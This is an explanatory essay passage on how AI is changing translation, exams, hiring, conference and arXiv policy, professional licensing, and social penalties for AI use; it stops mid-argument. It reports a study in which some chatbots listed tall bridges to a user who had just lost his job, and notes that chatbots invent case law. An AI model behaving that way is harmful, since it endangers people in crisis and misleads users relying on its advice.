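Most of what people want translated would never have gone to a professional. In the introduction to its post-editing standard, ISO cites as a benefit of the software that clients can have material translated that they otherwise could not. A tenant who reads only Tigrinya and gets an eviction notice can paste it into a chatbot that night. A translation error could hurt her, but so could waiting to learn what the notice says until a volunteer at the advice office finds someone who speaks her language.

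Cheap translation also opens markets. *The 2020s Political Economy of Machine Translation* (2020) reports that American exports through eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17 to 21 percent after the site introduced English–Spanish machine translation in 2014. That software was far worse than today's. Frey expects small businesses in places such as Nairobi and Dhaka to gain in the same way, by bidding for work abroad in languages their owners don't speak.

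So the value of a human check depends on what the reader would have had without the software. The Texas patient is entitled to a careful translation, and a hospital that saves money on the check makes him worse off. A rule against unchecked translation would have left the tenant with no translation. The difficult cases are institutions that used to pay for a translator and now say the machine is better than nothing.

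Peng notes that the software is weaker in languages with little text to learn from, whose speakers are also likely to have the fewest professional translators. The people who would benefit most from good machine translation are therefore the least likely to get it. A company that wanted to check the output in these languages might not find anyone who meets the standard.

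## How are exams, hiring and professional licences changing?

Translation clients rarely learn how closely anyone checked their text. Examiners, employers and conference committees similarly struggle to tell how much of the work people did themselves on essays, job applications and research papers. Many now watch people work or ask them to explain what they made, but they still have to decide whether to allow AI during the test. Licensing boards have always examined people, but chatbots now let someone get legal or medical advice without any practitioner for a board to examine.

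### Back to the exam hall

In a study published in 2024, researchers at the University of Reading in England submitted GPT-4's answers to take-home psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. Colleagues marked the answers as usual and raised no concerns about 94 percent of them. On average, GPT-4's answers scored about half a grade band higher than those of real students.

Professional bodies have been bringing candidates back to test centres. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global accounting body with over 250,000 members, began letting students take exams at home during the Covid-19 pandemic, but moved its scheduled exams back to centres in March 2026. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* gives evolving technology as the reason and doesn't mention AI. However, ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, linked the decision to cheating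 with AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*. The Law School Admission Council made a similar change to the LSAT, the main American law school entrance test, from August 2026.

ACCA still offers remote exams in countries where it has no centre, because students there would otherwise be shut out. They can earn the same qualification by a method that ACCA considers too risky elsewhere. If a student takes a remote exam in a different country from the one she chose when booking, ACCA cancels the result.

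A supervised exam shows what a person can do alone, but at work they will probably use AI. Since 2025 the University of Sydney has dealt with this by using two kinds of assessment. Students take secure assessments under supervision, and teachers generally can't forbid AI in the others. A Sydney degree therefore covers some skills that students have shown unaided and others that they have shown with any tools they chose.

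Oral exams are harder to fake than essays because the examiner can ask about any weak point in an answer. They are also slow, since examining 300 students for 25 minutes each takes a lecturer 125 hours, before any marking. Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University's business school, used an AI voice agent to question 36 students about their course projects, for about $15 in total. Many of the students found it more stressful than a written exam. At that price any university could afford oral exams, but students who take them at home could still get answers from a second AI.

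### Interviews with and without AI

Employers disagree about whether candidates should use AI in interviews. In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would hold at least one interview round in person, to make sure candidates knew the fundamentals. The same month Canva, an Australian design software company, announced that it expected candidates for many engineering jobs to use AI in technical interviews. Its interviewers had found that AI could solve their old questions within seconds, so they wrote longer and vaguer ones. Candidates with little experience of AI often did badly on these because they couldn't direct the software or tell when its suggestions were poor. Later that year Meta began giving candidates an AI assistant in one of its coding interviews.

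Both kinds of interview can make sense. Google's tests whether a programmer could notice a fault in code she didn't write, and Canva's is closer to her daily work. But if AI narrows the gap between candidates, an interview that allows it will separate them less well unless some questions are too hard for the AI. Employers will have to replace those questions each time the models improve.

In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of psychological research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. They estimated the correlation between each method and later performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A correlation of 0 means that the method predicts nothing, and 1 means that it predicts performance perfectly.

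| Selection method | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|
| Structured interview (every candidate gets the same questions and scoring) | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 |

Even the best of these methods leaves most of the differences in workers' job performance unexplained. Meeting candidates in person isn't enough either, because an unstructured interview predicts performance less than half as well as a structured one. Years of experience, which many licensing bodies and employers require, predict almost nothing in these studies, but the studies compare people who already have the job, not veterans with complete beginners.

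Some of the better evidence on professional exams comes from doctors. Researchers followed 3,424 doctors who took a Canadian clinical exam in the 1990s, in which candidates examined actors playing patients. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication later had 38 percent more complaints against them with regulators. The study counted either complaints filed or complaints upheld, depending on how each regulator kept its records. Canada and the United States both dropped their live clinical exams in 2021, after the pandemic had interrupted them.

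All this research measured people who worked without generative AI. An interview that predicted in 2015 who would write good code may predict less well now that AI agents write much of the code. Nobody yet has long-term results on whether people who do well in AI-assisted interviews later do well in the job.

### An old problem and a new kind of author

AI has pushed theoretical computer scientists towards testing authors, even though work in their field should be easy to judge without judging who wrote it. They study which problems computers can solve quickly and prove their results as mathematicians do, and a proof is correct or incorrect whoever wrote it.

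Suppose an engineer has to connect a thousand villages by cable and knows the price of each possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects every village is called a minimum spanning tree. Theorists measure a method for finding it by how the number of steps grows with the length of the price list. The best method that didn't rely on random choices took slightly more than a fixed number of steps per item. The extra factor grows so slowly that it stays below five for any list anyone could write down, and for decades nobody knew whether it was necessary.

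In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Engineers would hardly notice the improvement, but to theorists it was a major result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that his wife spent about two years on the problem. He quotes Khanna, Putterman and Song as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers checked the proof, then simplified and clarified it.

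Without that statement, a reader would have assumed that three people had solved a famous problem. An oral exam wouldn't have corrected the mistake, because anyone who has checked and simplified a proof can probably explain it well. The examiners would learn that the candidate understands the proof but not whether he could have found it. That may be enough for a university that wants someone to teach or to choose the next problem, but one that wants someone to find proofs might do better to spend the salary on computing time.

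### A video with every paper

STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, and acceptance there counts heavily when researchers in the field apply for jobs. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers of the 2027 meeting give their reasons for new rules. They write that AI tools let people solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them, and that such authors may be unable to answer basic questions after their talks. They also feared that papers would arrive too fast for a committee of 99 to discuss properly.

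STOC received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years, but its organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had risen by 50 and 66 percent in a year, and ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had received 60,000, three times as many as the year before. The list STOC published in early November contained 1,665 papers, or about 17 for each committee member if each paper is read only once. Some of these may have dropped out on 16 November, when the organisers treated any paper without a video as withdrawn.

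STOC's rules limit each author to five papers. Authors have to give their names, which STOC had hidden from reviewers in recent years, and let the organisers publish their submissions. Anyone may use AI, including the reviewers. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose substantive uses of AI, but not corrections to their own grammar.

The video is the part of the submission that tests the author. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a talk of 20 to 30 minutes by at least one author, who must appear on screen and may use AI to prepare slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering the proof. So a paper with a correct and important result could be rejected because its author explained it badly, even though the organisers say they are mainly judging the paper.

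The video is a useful signal only while it is hard to fake, which it probably is for now. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, predicts that reviewers would easily notice an AI-written script and that a convincing fake of the author would cost too much. But an author can rehearse a 25-minute talk on a proof she half understands, and nobody can interrupt a recording with an unexpected question that would expose the gaps. Only one author has to appear, so the video doesn't show whether the others understand the work. The post also warns that judging papers by their videos could hurt non-native English speakers.

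Organisers could learn more from ten minutes of live questions than from half an hour of video. Live questions on 1,665 papers would take about 280 hours, plus preparation, so organisers would probably have to reserve them for papers close to acceptance.

In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, Gasarch (2026) understands the rules to mean that admitting to AI use doesn't count against submitters. If so, they have no reason to lie about it. He asks what reviewers should do with the information, since they should look for errors in every paper anyway. One possible answer is that disclosures let organisers learn how the field is changing, which requires most authors to be honest but doesn't require a decision about any one of them. The Nebula Awards' rule, by contrast, gives writers a reason to hide their use of AI.

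### Hiring theorists

Departments can't treat disclosures of AI use so lightly, because they are hiring the person. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026), a former department chair, expects authors to word their disclosures carefully, or misleadingly, once committees use them to compare candidates. Theorists list authors alphabetically, so committees already found it hard to tell who had done what. Recommendation letters used to help a little, but many now seem to be AI-generated. He also worries that departments will reward good prompting and access to more expensive models.

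He recommends a statement by a group of theory faculty, who want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and to test how thoroughly the candidate understands them, for example in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard. Asking for three papers instead of thirty removes most of the benefit of generating many and leaves time to question the candidate about each.

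The July 2026 date helps people who already have a record. A theorist with fifteen papers from before that month can show all fifteen plus three later ones, while a student who starts publishing in 2027 can show only three. Committees have a reason to trust older papers more, since AI was worse at proving theorems then, but beginners have no older papers to show. The rule's effect will fade as those papers become less relevant.

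Some theorists think such changes are too small. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student in applied mathematics, urges departments to decide which activities will still be valuable as AI improves and to put them in this year's job advertisements. Reingold (2026), a computer scientist at Stanford, writes in *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* that adjusting publication rules is worthwhile but becomes a kind of bargaining when people hope it will keep their work more or less the same. The chairs of FOCS, the other leading theory conference, are still asking their community what to do. Their *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) is open until 4 January 2027.

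### A ration for papers

arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, chose a rule that doesn't judge anyone. Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit two papers a month. According to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, a person may also have only three submissions under consideration at once, and rejected papers count towards the total.

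arXiv's volunteer moderators used to restrict only the few people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains on arXiv's behalf that AI has made that natural limit uncertain, and describes the cap as a stopgap. In September 2026 the site received 40,363 papers, compared with 20,569 two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support requests.

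The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. A researcher who works alone can't do that, so the limit, though meant to treat everyone equally, is stricter for her than for a member of a team of fifty.

Avasthi objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month. Some researchers can now go from a question to a result in days, and she argues that the work is still human when people choose the questions and judge the results. A limit on numbers also applies equally to her and to someone posting three empty papers. But moderators can tell the two apart only by reading their papers, and arXiv limited submissions because its moderators were running out of time to read.

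### Practising law without a licence

The lawyer in the tenants' advice office might have told the volunteer that she was breaking the law. American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practise law, and officials can prosecute or sue others for unauthorised practice. States define practice differently, but courts often separate legal information, which anyone may give, from advice about someone's own situation. A leaflet listing the deadlines for returning a deposit is information, while telling a tenant that his landlord has missed the deadline and that he should claim the money is advice. England and Wales restrict only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, to authorised people, so the volunteer could write her letter there.

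Chatbots usually give the second kind of answer, because people describe their own problem and ask what to do. A federal court in Texas dealt with a simpler version of the question in January 1999, when it ruled that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in wills and leases, counted as practising law without a licence. Within months the state legislature changed its definition of practising law to exclude software that clearly states it can't replace a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then threw out the ruling.

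Regulators have also used ordinary consumer protection law. DoNotPay, an American company, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether its answers were as good as a human lawyer's. Under an order that became final in February 2025, the company paid $193,000 and had to stop making such claims without evidence. The commission had to decide only whether customers got what the advertisements promised, not whether the software was practising law.

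In March 2026 the American arm of Nippon Life, a Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago. It alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, and that the insurer had to pay lawyers to answer her many filings. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit. The case is unusual because the rule against unlicensed practice exists mainly to protect clients, and here the client's opponent is asking a court to enforce it.

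A bill introduced in the New York Senate in 2025 would go further by letting people sue a chatbot's owner for harm caused by advice that only a licensed professional could lawfully give, in fields including law and medicine. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not protect the owner. A clear notice does protect a software company under the Texas rule, so the same chatbot could be lawful in Texas but expose its owner to lawsuits in New York.

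New York is also defending its existing rules against unlicensed legal advice, even when the advice is free. Upsolve, a non-profit, planned to train volunteers who aren't lawyers to advise people sued over debts on filling in a one-page court form. A federal judge allowed the plan in 2022 on free-speech grounds. In September 2025 an appeals court threw out that decision and told the judge to apply a test that is easier for the state to pass. The dispute began before ChatGPT, but if the courts let Upsolve's volunteers give advice, it would be harder for the state to stop volunteers who give advice using a chatbot.

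### Chatbots as therapists

American states have moved faster on mental health. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy. Licensed therapists may use it for administrative work and some other support, but AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. The ban doesn't cover religious counselling, peer support or self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so it may not apply to a general chatbot that people talk to when they are unhappy. Nevada passed a similar law in 2025, with fines of up to $15,000. It also bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to tell users that they aren't human.

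Since January 2026, California has barred AI companies from using terms, letters or design features that imply that a user is getting care from someone with a health-care licence. They can still sell a chatbot that discusses symptoms, so long as they don't present it as a doctor or nurse. The Californian rule is more like the protection of a certificate, because it controls the title and not the work, while the Illinois rule works like a licence.

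These laws could still be challenged in court. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of light regulation.

California's approach is easier to justify, because someone who wrongly believes she is talking to a licensed psychologist is deceived even if the advice is good. There is also a case for banning the work itself to protect people in crisis, who are badly placed to recognise a bad answer. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and other universities told chatbots that a user had just lost his job and wanted to know which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres, and some chatbots listed the bridges.

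But a ban also stops products that help. In a trial published in 2025, Dartmouth College researchers gave a chatbot called Therabot to some of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, while the others waited. Among users with depression, symptoms of the condition fell by 51 percent on average, considerably more than among those who waited. Staff monitored the conversations, and the trial compared the chatbot with no treatment rather than with a therapist. Many people who can't find or afford a therapist have the same two options.

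### Licensing the software

Some lawmakers and researchers would rather license AI than ban it. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in January 2025 and sent to committee, would let AI prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved it. In January 2026 Utah began a narrower pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for some long-term conditions without a doctor's decision. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and the pilot excludes controlled substances.

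In May 2025 England's solicitors' regulator used its existing system to authorise Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. The software may not suggest case law, which chatbots were known to invent, and named solicitors are responsible for what it produces. Because the regulator licensed a firm, which can lose its authorisation and compensate clients, it didn't have to decide whether software can be a lawyer.

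A doctor's licence depends on an exam, a period of supervised practice and the threat of losing it. Software can easily meet the first requirement, since GPT-4 passed medical and legal licensing exams in 2023. But the exam is a poor test for software, because examiners chose the questions to reveal gaps in people's knowledge, not the mistakes that language models make. Utah's 250 reviewed prescription renewals resemble supervised practice. Discipline is harder to apply to software, because a doctor fears losing her livelihood, while only the company behind the software can have that fear. A licence would also have to expire when the company changed the model, or the regulator would be vouching for untested software.

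### Do licences improve quality or raise prices?

Economists have found much clearer effects of licensing on prices than on quality. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices in nine of eleven studies, usually by 3 to 16 percent, and with better quality in only two of twelve. Quality is harder to measure than price, so the studies may have missed some improvements.

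Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle tested whether stricter licensing of dentists improves dental health by comparing the teeth of new Air Force recruits who had grown up in different American states. Recruits from states with stricter licensing didn't have healthier teeth, although dental care there cost about 11 percent more. More recently, Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an online marketplace for home repairs where customers could see whether a tradesperson had a licence. Customers focused much more on prices and reviews than on licences. Stricter state rules were associated with less competition and higher prices but not with more satisfied customers, though customers may not notice safety problems such as dangerous wiring.

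The best evidence for licensing comes from childbirth. American states began to license midwives at different times in the early twentieth century, and Mark Anderson and colleagues estimate that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 percent. Many midwives then had no training, and they learned basic hygiene under the new rules. The dental study compared stricter and looser rules among dentists who all had degrees. Both results make sense if licensing helps mostly by excluding people who lack basic competence, and raising the requirements further adds little.

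Licences can also harm people who go without a service because of its price. In 1981 Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston reported more accidental electrocutions in states with stricter rules for electricians, perhaps because more people did their own wiring. The result is only suggestive, because states differ in other ways. More reliable evidence, consistent with this result, comes from nurse practitioners. When American states let them do more without a doctor's supervision, the price of a child's routine check-up fell by 3 to 16 percent, and infant deaths and malpractice insurance premiums didn't change.

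None of these studies included AI, and it changes the comparison. Unlicensed midwives in 1910 were dangerous, so excluding them saved lives. If a chatbot's advice is already close to a lawyer's on ordinary questions, excluding it would improve the average answer very little, and the improvement would shrink with each new model. The price difference is also far greater than 16 percent, because many chatbots are free. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems.

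Suppose a lawyer gives a tenant the right answer 95 percent of the time, a chatbot 85 percent, and a tenant working alone 50 percent. Of 100 tenants, ten can afford a lawyer. If only lawyers may use chatbots, about 55 of the 100 get the right answer. If all the tenants use a chatbot, including the ten who would have hired a lawyer, 85 do. At these accuracy rates, the restriction would give better results only if at least 78 of the 100 would hire a lawyer when they couldn't use a chatbot. If the chatbot were right less than half the time, the restriction would improve results for tenants with and without lawyers.

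Regulators would need to know how often a chatbot is right and what its users would do without it. The alternative differs between fields. Few people would attempt surgery without a surgeon, but most people with a small legal problem already manage without a lawyer. Average accuracy also hides the risk that a fault can make a widely used chatbot give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, whereas an incompetent dentist harms only his own patients. If somebody notices the fault, the company can correct it for all users at once.

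A ban on AI advice would be hard to enforce on tenants, who can ask a chatbot at home. It would mostly affect those with something to lose, such as the volunteer's office, which would have to stop her from typing in a tenant's question. The tenant could still type it in himself, but without the help of the person most likely to ask what date is on the tenancy agreement.

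## Is it fair to reject work because AI helped make it?

Suppose a volunteer uses a chatbot to draft a letter that the law allows her to write, and every line is correct. A lawyer may still think less of the letter, and of her, because she used AI. Many people in experiments react this way even when the work is just as good. This reaction is hard to defend when someone simply needs the letter, but easier when the work is supposed to show what its maker can do or when part of its value is that a person made it.

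### The cost of being seen to use AI

Reif, Larrick and Soll ran four experiments with 4,439 people for *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025). In one experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody, and rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others. In another, 1,718 people played hiring managers whose own pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while managers who often used it were more likely to choose daily users.

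The penalty also depended on the job, and AI users seemed slightly better suited than other candidates to sending personalised emails. In *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Dolan (2025) quotes Reif's caution that the raters were judging strangers, so the effect may be weaker among people who work together.

Using AI can also cost people money. In *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues asked 505 people to set a real bonus of up to $5 for a gig worker who had written a social media post about a coffee maker. The researchers decided at random whether to say that the worker had used AI, and the posts were the same in both groups. The average bonus was $2.28 with the AI label and $3.27 without it.

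Kim and colleagues also tested whether people object to all help or only to help from AI. They asked participants what they would pay a graphic designer for an advertisement. The average was $48.60 if she worked alone, $35.30 if she used AI and $53.60 if another designer helped her. Participants may have offered more for two designers because they thought the fee would be shared, but they weren't punishing her for needing help.

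Some people will pay to punish AI use. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) paid people bonuses of up to £1 for counting emojis in five crowded grids. Some of the counters could press a button to see an AI's answer, which was always right. Then 491 people in Britain received 40p each, which they could keep or spend on destroying a counter's bonus, with each penny destroying 5p. All the counters they judged had perfect scores. On average, the judges destroyed about 10 percent of the bonus of a counter who had ignored the button and 36 percent of the bonus of one who had used it every time, although the rules allowed it. But half the judges destroyed 20 percent or less of the heaviest users' bonuses.

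Workers who expect their work to be rejected because AI helped make it may use AI less than they should. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to identify blurred images. After answering each one, they saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 85 percent of the time and could switch to its answer. A recruitment specialist then scored them, and the scores influenced who got a second job at double the pay. Freelancers who knew the specialist would see how often they switched did so in 26.2 percent of cases, compared with 30.5 percent for the others. They were also less accurate, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent.

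Almog had told the freelancers that the specialist would consider only how accurate they were likely to be next time, but they were probably right to worry. Almog later rehired some of them and had them rate one another. Raters earned more only if the person they were paired with was accurate, yet they treated three extra switches as slightly worse than one wrong answer. Someone with 40 right answers and 15 switches would rank just below someone with 39 right answers and 12 switches.

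### Who pays most

The evidence on who is penalized most is mixed. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code, telling some that its author had used AI and others that the author hadn't. The engineers rated the author's competence 9 percent lower when told that AI had helped. The penalty was 6 percent for men and 13 percent for women, according to LeadDev, and it reached 26 percent when men who didn't use AI rated women who did. Fortune (2026) describes a similar test by Zehra Chatoo, founder of the think tank Code For Good Now, using AI-written résumés that were identical except for the name. Reviewers were 22 percent more likely to question whether they could trust Emily Clarke than James Clarke, and twice as likely to doubt her competence.

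But Reif and colleagues varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions and found the same penalty for using AI across these groups. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated invented family doctors as less warm and less competent if they said they used AI, largely regardless of who the doctor was. The freelancers in Almog's study also reacted similarly across demographic groups. Women may face a larger penalty mainly in fields such as programming, where people already doubt their competence.

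The groups people suspect of using AI may differ from the groups they punish for admitting it. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2025) had people judge writing attributed to invented freelancers. Participants suspected men more often than women, and people with East Asian-looking profiles more often than white Americans. They were less willing to hire anyone they suspected.

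Workers without a firm contract also seem to lose more pay for using AI. Kim and colleagues asked people to set a bonus for a web designer who had used AI. They thought she deserved less credit, and this lowered her bonus by about $27 when $100 was only the company's usual bonus, and by about $17 when her contract promised $100.

As with pictures labelled as AI-made, part of the penalty may reflect a reasonable inference about the maker's skill. But that doesn't justify paying a dollar less for an equally good post about a coffee maker. Nor does it explain why women would be penalized more than men for identical code, unless the reviewer already assumed that women were worse programmers.

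### Four arguments for rejection

People who think it fair to reject AI-assisted work usually rely on one or more of these arguments:

| | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | People deserve credit for the effort they make. AI users make little effort. | Their work deserves little or no credit. |
| Honesty | Readers assume that the named author did the work. An author who hides AI's part lets them believe something false. | Gatekeepers may reject the work as deceptive. |
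| Responsibility | Whoever submits work must be able to answer for its mistakes. People who relied on AI can't. | Gatekeepers shouldn't accept their work. |
| Volume | Gatekeepers have limited time to check work. If they accept AI-assisted work, they will get more poor work than they can check. | They should refuse all of it. |

The argument from effort explains the emoji experiment well, since counting requires only effort. But effort is a poor measure of what work is worth to the person who receives it. A letter that took all evening is no more useful to a tenant than an equally good one that took ten minutes. Some AI users also work hard, as Jason Allen says he did on his prize-winning picture.

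Effort does matter when the purpose of an activity is to show it. A runner who takes a taxi to the finish of a marathon hasn't run the marathon. The same is true of school exercises, some prizes and personal messages. University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people judged others much more harshly for using AI on social tasks than on practical ones such as writing code. Jim Everett, one of the researchers, said that using AI for a social task makes people think you care less about it. A friend who receives an apology written by a chatbot has reason to feel cheated, even if it is well worded.

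The argument from honesty depends on what readers assume. Many people who buy a politician's memoir expect that a ghostwriter helped, so silence about it misleads few of them. Readers of a first novel usually expect that the author wrote it. These assumptions can change, and *Inspired or entitled?* argues that knowing who uses AI reveals less about people as its use becomes standard. The argument from honesty supports a duty to disclose AI help rather than a ban, because it gives no reason to reject work whose author is open about that help.

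The argument from responsibility is the strongest of the four when mistakes are hard to see. But its second premise is false for some AI users, and people with expert training can fail the same test, as three experts in the data science study did. A gatekeeper who questions everyone will catch anyone who fails, with or without expert training, and accept the people who used AI and understood the result. It may also be enough if someone else can answer for the work. If the lawyer checks the volunteer's letter and signs it, the tenant has a qualified person to hold responsible.

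One argument for rejecting AI-assisted work is that there are too many submissions to review. This can justify refusing even a good piece, as a deadline can, because an overworked maintainer or juror can't find the good pieces in time. But limiting how much each person may submit also reduces the number of submissions, and it doesn't exclude careful people who use AI. The case for a ban also weakens when the tools improve, as the curl project found with its security reports.

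None of these arguments justifies rejecting good work whose maker is open about using AI and can explain the result, as long as gatekeepers can handle the number of submissions. The exceptions are when the gatekeeper wants to know what someone can do alone, or wants something only a person can supply, such as a memory. The artists' objection about consent would still apply.

### The argument from access

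A strong reason to accept AI help is that people have always had other help, and access to it was never equal. A novelist with money can hire an editor, and a student with educated parents can ask them to read her essay. In Kim's experiment, the designer who got help from a colleague was paid more. A rule that forbids AI but allows these helpers favours people who can get them. It is hardest on people who used a chatbot because they couldn't afford other help, such as someone writing in her third language or a dyslexic man who dictates his ideas and needs help arranging them.

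This argument works better for AI help with expression than for AI help with knowledge. The woman writing in her third language knows what she wants to say, and AI removes an obstacle that has nothing to do with the quality of her ideas. Someone who couldn't afford to train as a pharmacist also faces an unfair obstacle, but a chatbot that writes his answers doesn't give him the training his customers need him to have.

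In *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use*, a commentary without new data, Dupree and Liang (2026) suggest a vicious circle in which people who expect others to doubt their competence have more reason to get help from AI, and others are then quicker to treat that help as proof of incompetence. They describe three ways to respond: decline AI, document every use, or disguise it. They cite a survey of more than 48,000 employees worldwide in which 57 percent said they disguised their use. The people most likely to face questions have to spend the most time documenting theirs.

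### Is disapproval of AI a defence of class?

In *AI Could Have Written This*, Sarkar (2025), a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the phrase in his title is a classist slur. He says AI lets people without an expensive education do competent office and creative work, which threatens professionals whose status depends on few others being able to do it. He thinks these professionals respond by shaming AI users, often without realising why, and calls this a form of boundary-work, in Gieryn's sense.

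Sarkar compares this shaming with sumptuary laws, which reserved certain goods for people of high rank. Henry VIII, for example, forbade anyone below a knight to wear crimson or blue velvet. Sarkar argues that rulers needed such laws only once people of lower rank could get the velvet. As an example of the harm, he notes that many readers treat the word "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT, but it is common in Nigerian English, so they suspect Nigerians for writing normally. He admits that he now avoids the word.

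Sarkar's theory fits lawyers and novelists better than it fits the experiments. No profession guards emoji-counting, yet participants spent money to punish people who used AI for it. The harshest judges in several studies rarely used AI, so they may have been unfamiliar with it rather than defending their class. Sarkar's employer, Microsoft, profits when people feel comfortable using AI, though that doesn't make him wrong.

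Even if the theory is right, professionals protecting their status may also have a good argument. Sarkar accepts this and warns that people could use the charge of classism to dismiss real complaints about AI. The charge can also be made against AI optimists, as in *AI optimism is a class privilege* (Collinsworth, 2025).

### The NaNoWriMo dispute

National Novel Writing Month, or NaNoWriMo, began in the 1990s as a group challenge to write a 50,000-word manuscript in November and later became a non-profit. At the start of September 2024 it published its position on AI. It didn't tell members whether to use AI, but said that "categorical condemnation" of AI had "classist and ableist undertones", as 404 Media reported. It argued that writers differ in their abilities, education and command of the language they write in, and that some need help that others don't.

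NaNoWriMo's position made many writers furious, and at least one board member resigned, according to The Washington Times (2024). The novelist Daniel José Older called the position "vile, craven, and unconscionable", according to The Week's *A national writers nonprofit is the latest front in the war*. He accused the organisation of using the language of injustice to protect its business, since one of its sponsors, ProWritingAid, sold AI writing tools. Jane Friedman, who writes about publishing, noted that far more of the statement was about the faults of AI's critics than about its neutrality. NaNoWriMo soon revised it to acknowledge "bad actors in the AI space", but The Decoder reported that it still held that disadvantaged and disabled writers needed AI.

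Some of the strongest objections came from disabled writers, whom the statement claimed to defend. They said that disabled people had always written without AI and that it was insulting to suggest they couldn't. A Reddit user quoted by The Decoder similarly objected that the statement implied poorer people's writing needed AI before anyone would want to read it. Most writers in every group are pessimistic about what AI will do to their industry, and disabled writers tend to be more pessimistic than others.

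NaNoWriMo conflated two claims. The first, that AI helps some disabled people write, is probably true, and NaNoWriMo's critics didn't have to deny it. The second, that people who condemn AI are therefore prejudiced against disabled people, doesn't follow, because they may be worried about lost work or about training without consent. Disabled writers can disagree about AI, as other writers do, and an organisation that speaks for them should first find out what they think.

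The argument from access was also weak in this setting, because NaNoWriMo had no jury to keep anyone out. Participants likewise had little ground for objecting when someone else used a chatbot, since it took nothing from them. Access matters much more where a writer can lose a place, a prize or a job.

### Three rules for the same contest

Suppose a tenants' charity offers £500 for the best true account of an eviction. Marta's landlord evicted her last year. She writes about it in Polish and has a chatbot translate it into English. Owen, who has never rented a home, asks a chatbot to make up a story. Ruth writes about her own eviction, in English and without AI. Marta's and Owen's entries are equally good, and Ruth's is nearly as good.

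If the charity bans AI, Marta has to stay out or lie about using it. Owen was already planning to lie about the eviction, so the ban stops him only if the charity catches him. A detector wouldn't help much, because it might flag both entries and couldn't show that Marta's was true. The ban is easy to understand and discourages casual entrants. It rewards Ruth, but it also rewards anyone who hides AI use well, and it shuts out Marta, who has the kind of story the charity wanted.

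If the charity allows AI but requires entrants to declare it, Marta declares the translation and Owen says nothing. If a judge then cut her score by 30 percent, as people cut bonuses in Kim's experiment, she would finish behind Ruth, and Owen would win. A disclosure rule is supposed to reward honesty, but it rewards entrants who hide their AI use when those who admit it are penalized.

The bonus experiment gives an idea of how strong this incentive is. A worker who admitted using AI lost 99 cents of a $3.27 bonus. Suppose that she could deny it instead, and would lose the whole bonus if the manager found out. Denying it would pay unless her chance of being caught was above 30 percent:

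chance of being caught at which lying stops paying = cost of admitting AI use ÷ cost of being caught lying

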